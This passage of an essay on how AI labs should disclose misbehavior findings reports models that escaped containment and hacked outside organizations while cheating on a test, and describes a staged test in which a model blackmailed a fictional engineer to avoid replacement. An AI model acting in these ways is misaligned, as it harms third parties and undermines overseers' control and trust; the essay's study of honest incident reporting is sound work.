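- **Culture.** Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that the strategy may work differently in Western and non-Western countries.

The findings on suspicion and reputation suggest opposite effects for AI labs, which many people both distrust and suspect of marketing. A lab probably gains something with people who merely think badly of it, but little with people who already regard its warnings as advertising. It is also unclear which type of crisis an incident would be, because a model that attacks a company looks like a product defect, while ignoring warnings about it for weeks looks like a moral failure. Nearly all the participants in the Brian experiments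 were Canadian students judging a man they had never heard of, so the effect on a famous company could easily be smaller.

Speaking first also brings less credit if the truth was about to come out anyway. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which people found a confession more credible when nobody else was likely to have discovered the wrongdoing. By that standard, a lab deserves the most credit for publishing a test finding, because outsiders might never have learned about it. But people are also most likely to ask what the lab gains by publishing such a finding.

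OpenAI was the first to disclose its own responsibility, though not the first to disclose the attack. Its later disclosures came more slowly. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's first account did not explain how the models had worked together or how its internal controls had failed. John Schulman, a co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. In late September, after a wider review, the company said it had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. The AI critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had stalled throughout (*OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, 2026).

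This pace is defensible, because reviewing months of activity by thousands of agents takes time and a hasty list of victims would have contained mistakes. But if a lab says nothing during its review, the public can't tell whether it is being careful or reluctant. A lab can show the difference by announcing the date of its next update and publishing on that date, even if only to report that the review is unfinished.

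### What should the report say?

Labs and evaluators should first say whether the behavior affected anyone outside the test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automated entry in a public database, similarly distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have.

Reports should also state how often the behavior occurred and out of how many attempts. "The model blackmailed someone in 84% of runs" means little if there were six runs. The number of attempts matters even more when the results are reassuring. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean record in 300 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, and a rate just below that could still mean many cases in a widely used product.

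A model's misbehavior rate also depends on the test conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, according to the security news site CyberScoop. For example, a model that did this in 20% of test runs might do it in fewer than 0.2% of runs in the product. Labs and evaluators should publish both figures, because the first alone would exaggerate the danger to ChatGPT's users and the second alone would hide what the model can do when a company removes its safeguards. OpenAI has an interest in the lower figure, so it should also let outsiders repeat the comparison.

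Readers also need to know what prompted the behavior. Quanta Magazine criticizes the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 for telling an alarming story about the model without mentioning the human prompts and interventions that helped produce it. For the July attack, it helps to know that a few of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models reached the same conclusion, and that this seems to have led them to cheat. This detail helps readers predict where similar trouble might occur, such as when an office gives an AI agent a task that nobody can complete honestly.

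Here is how a lab might announce a blackmail finding badly. The lab and all its figures are invented.

> Our most powerful model yet will resort to blackmail to save itself. In safety testing, it threatened to expose an engineer's affair 84% of the time. Congress must act before it is too late.

The same lab could have written this:

> In a staged test, our model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair in 168 of 200 runs. No real person received a threat. We searched 2 million customer conversations for similar threats and found none, but our search could have missed some. We wrote the scenario so that the model could only make the threat or accept replacement, and we revised it 14 times before the final version. We also told the model to consider its long-term goals. Without that instruction, it made the threat in 61 of 200 runs. We don't know how often a model will face a choice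 like this in real use. We would be more worried if it made threats when it had other ways to object, and less worried if outside testers could not reproduce our result. We are publishing the prompts and transcripts today so that they can try.

Apart from the prediction that the model "will" blackmail people, the first version contains no outright lies. But a reader would probably think that the engineer was real and that the model often blackmails people. The second version already includes answers to the critics' best questions. Someone who suspects that the researchers kept revising the scenario until the model misbehaved can see how many revisions there were and judge how much the instruction about goals mattered.

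Journalists are unlikely to print three paragraphs, and many people read only headlines. Several headlines about the real blackmail test left out that it was staged. The words "staged test" and "fictional" therefore belong in the first sentence, where a journalist would have to cut them deliberately. The lab could also suggest an accurate headline, such as "AI model threatens fictional engineer in most runs of a staged test." This is duller than a headline that leaves out the staging, and some editors will ignore it.

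### What do false alarms cost?

People may stop listening to warnings if nothing bad follows them. Tornado forecasting is the best place to study this, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the rate differs from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for other reasons, and a statistical comparison may not account for all of them.

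Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were in their area. About 65% rated their frequency at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the true rate did not predict their answers. The researchers urge significant caution about their result. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the Southeast and found that the actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people protected themselves.

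In a laboratory experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of freezing made them follow the advice more and decide better. This is the most direct support for publishing rates and uncertainties, though roads are a less emotional subject than rogue AI.

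Staying silent also has drawbacks. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that failures to warn before deadly eruptions, including those at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand, brought lasting criticism. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, not as predictions of an eruption. After a false alarm, openness about what went wrong can reduce skepticism, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023).

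This research transfers to AI only loosely. People have to act within minutes of a tornado warning, and by evening they know whether the tornado came. Most readers of a report on AI misbehavior have nothing to do in response, and decades could pass before anyone knows whether the larger danger was real, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. But people remember specific predictions that look foolish later. Critics still bring up OpenAI's 2019 warning that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, partly because the company released it within months.

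An evaluator can limit this risk by claiming only what it has found, such as that a model made threats in a staged test. That claim will remain true even if no model ever blackmails anyone, whereas a prediction that models will soon blackmail their users would become a false alarm. An organization that publishes many test findings should also say which ones worry it most, so that the public doesn't treat every report as equally serious.

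### Should evaluators recommend policy?

When the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden, it lost the trust of many Trump supporters without clearly changing anyone's view of the candidates. An evaluator who ends an incident report with praise for a party's bill could lose trust in a similar way. The comparison isn't exact, because endorsing a candidate is more partisan than recommending a safety rule, and most safety rules for AI are popular in both parties. But a reader who dislikes the rule still has reason to suspect that the evaluator went looking for a finding to support it.

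There is also a serious case for evaluators recommending policy when they report an incident. They often know better than anyone else which rules would have prevented it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, wrote afterward that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily (quoted in Jackson and Ford). She had just spent six days working with voluntary access, and it would be strange to ask her not to share what she concluded from it. If evaluators stay silent, the discussion can still become political, because lobbyists are left to explain what the finding means. And if Birkland is right that disasters change policy mainly when someone has a proposal ready, an evaluator without one may miss the chance to change policy.

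This argument is strongest for recommendations that follow closely from the evaluator's own work. A chemist who finds lead in a town's water should tell people not to drink it, but she has no special authority on which tax should pay for new pipes. Similarly, investigators who lacked data can say with authority that such investigations need more of it. Whether the country should pause AI development, however, depends on competition with China, the value of new medicines and much else that they didn't investigate.

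A reasonable compromise is to publish the findings first and the recommendations in a separate document, signed by the people who endorse them. Readers can then accept one and reject the other. The recommendations will get less attention, and hostile commentators will connect the two documents anyway, so separating them helps mainly with readers who are trying to be fair.

Permanent institutions could also relieve some of the pressure on individual evaluators. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a proposal for a center that would collect known flaws and track what developers do about them, along with legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. If such a center published every serious finding in the same format, readers could infer less about anyone's political aims from the decision to publish. That would work only if both parties trusted the center,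 and a federal center might lose one party's trust whenever the presidency changed parties.

### How could a lab learn whether its report worked?

Press coverage and website traffic measure a report's reach, but not what people learned from it. A better method is to interview a panel before the disclosure, show randomly chosen members different versions of the report when it comes out, and interview everyone again a few days and a month later.

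Labs usually know when they will disclose a test finding, so they could give independent researchers time to prepare. Even after the July attack, researchers had time, because OpenAI said on July 24 that it would publish a technical report and released it on August 26. They could have spent that month recruiting a panel and recording what its members believed and whom they trusted.

One group would read the lab's summary, a second the same facts from the outside investigators, a third a summary that also recommended a law, and a fourth something on an unrelated topic. News coverage would reach all four groups and make them more alike over time, so the first follow-up should come quickly. Comparing the parties' responses would take thousands of people per party, but a smaller panel could show which version people understood best overall.

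The researchers should measure understanding separately from concern. They could ask readers whether the incident was a test, whether it harmed anyone, and roughly how often the behavior happens in ordinary use, and compare the answers with the facts. For example, after the first blackmail announcement, 70% of readers might be worried but only 30% know that the engineer was fictional. After the second, 55% might be worried and 80% know that he was fictional. A campaigner who counted only worried readers would choose the first version, even though most of its readers had misunderstood what happened.

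### When accuracy and alarm conflict

Some people who work on AI risk would defend the campaigner. If the danger is real and the public underestimates it, an exaggerated report might leave people with a more accurate level of concern than a careful one would. A dry technical document can also skew readers' judgment by making a serious problem sound routine. And if the worst case is human extinction, a little exaggeration may seem justified to get attention.

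If evaluators publish alarming reports whether or not a model is dangerous, a sensible reader should ignore them. Exaggeration therefore persuades only people who haven't noticed it. Some of them will be the evaluator's allies, who may then put money and political effort into the wrong problem. Critics who do notice have a good reason to dismiss the next report, which may describe something worse.

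Informed concern is also more useful than alarm. Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to rank AI among their top issues, so frightening more people might not achieve much. People who understand that a model attacked a company because it was trying to cheat on a test can ask what other tasks might lead to similar behavior, which they couldn't do if they had only learned to be afraid of AI.

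Labs should describe an incident accurately, even when the accurate word is more alarming. Marcus objected that OpenAI's September update called its models' attacks on other organizations "interactions." If a model broke into someone's servers, "attack" is the more accurate word.
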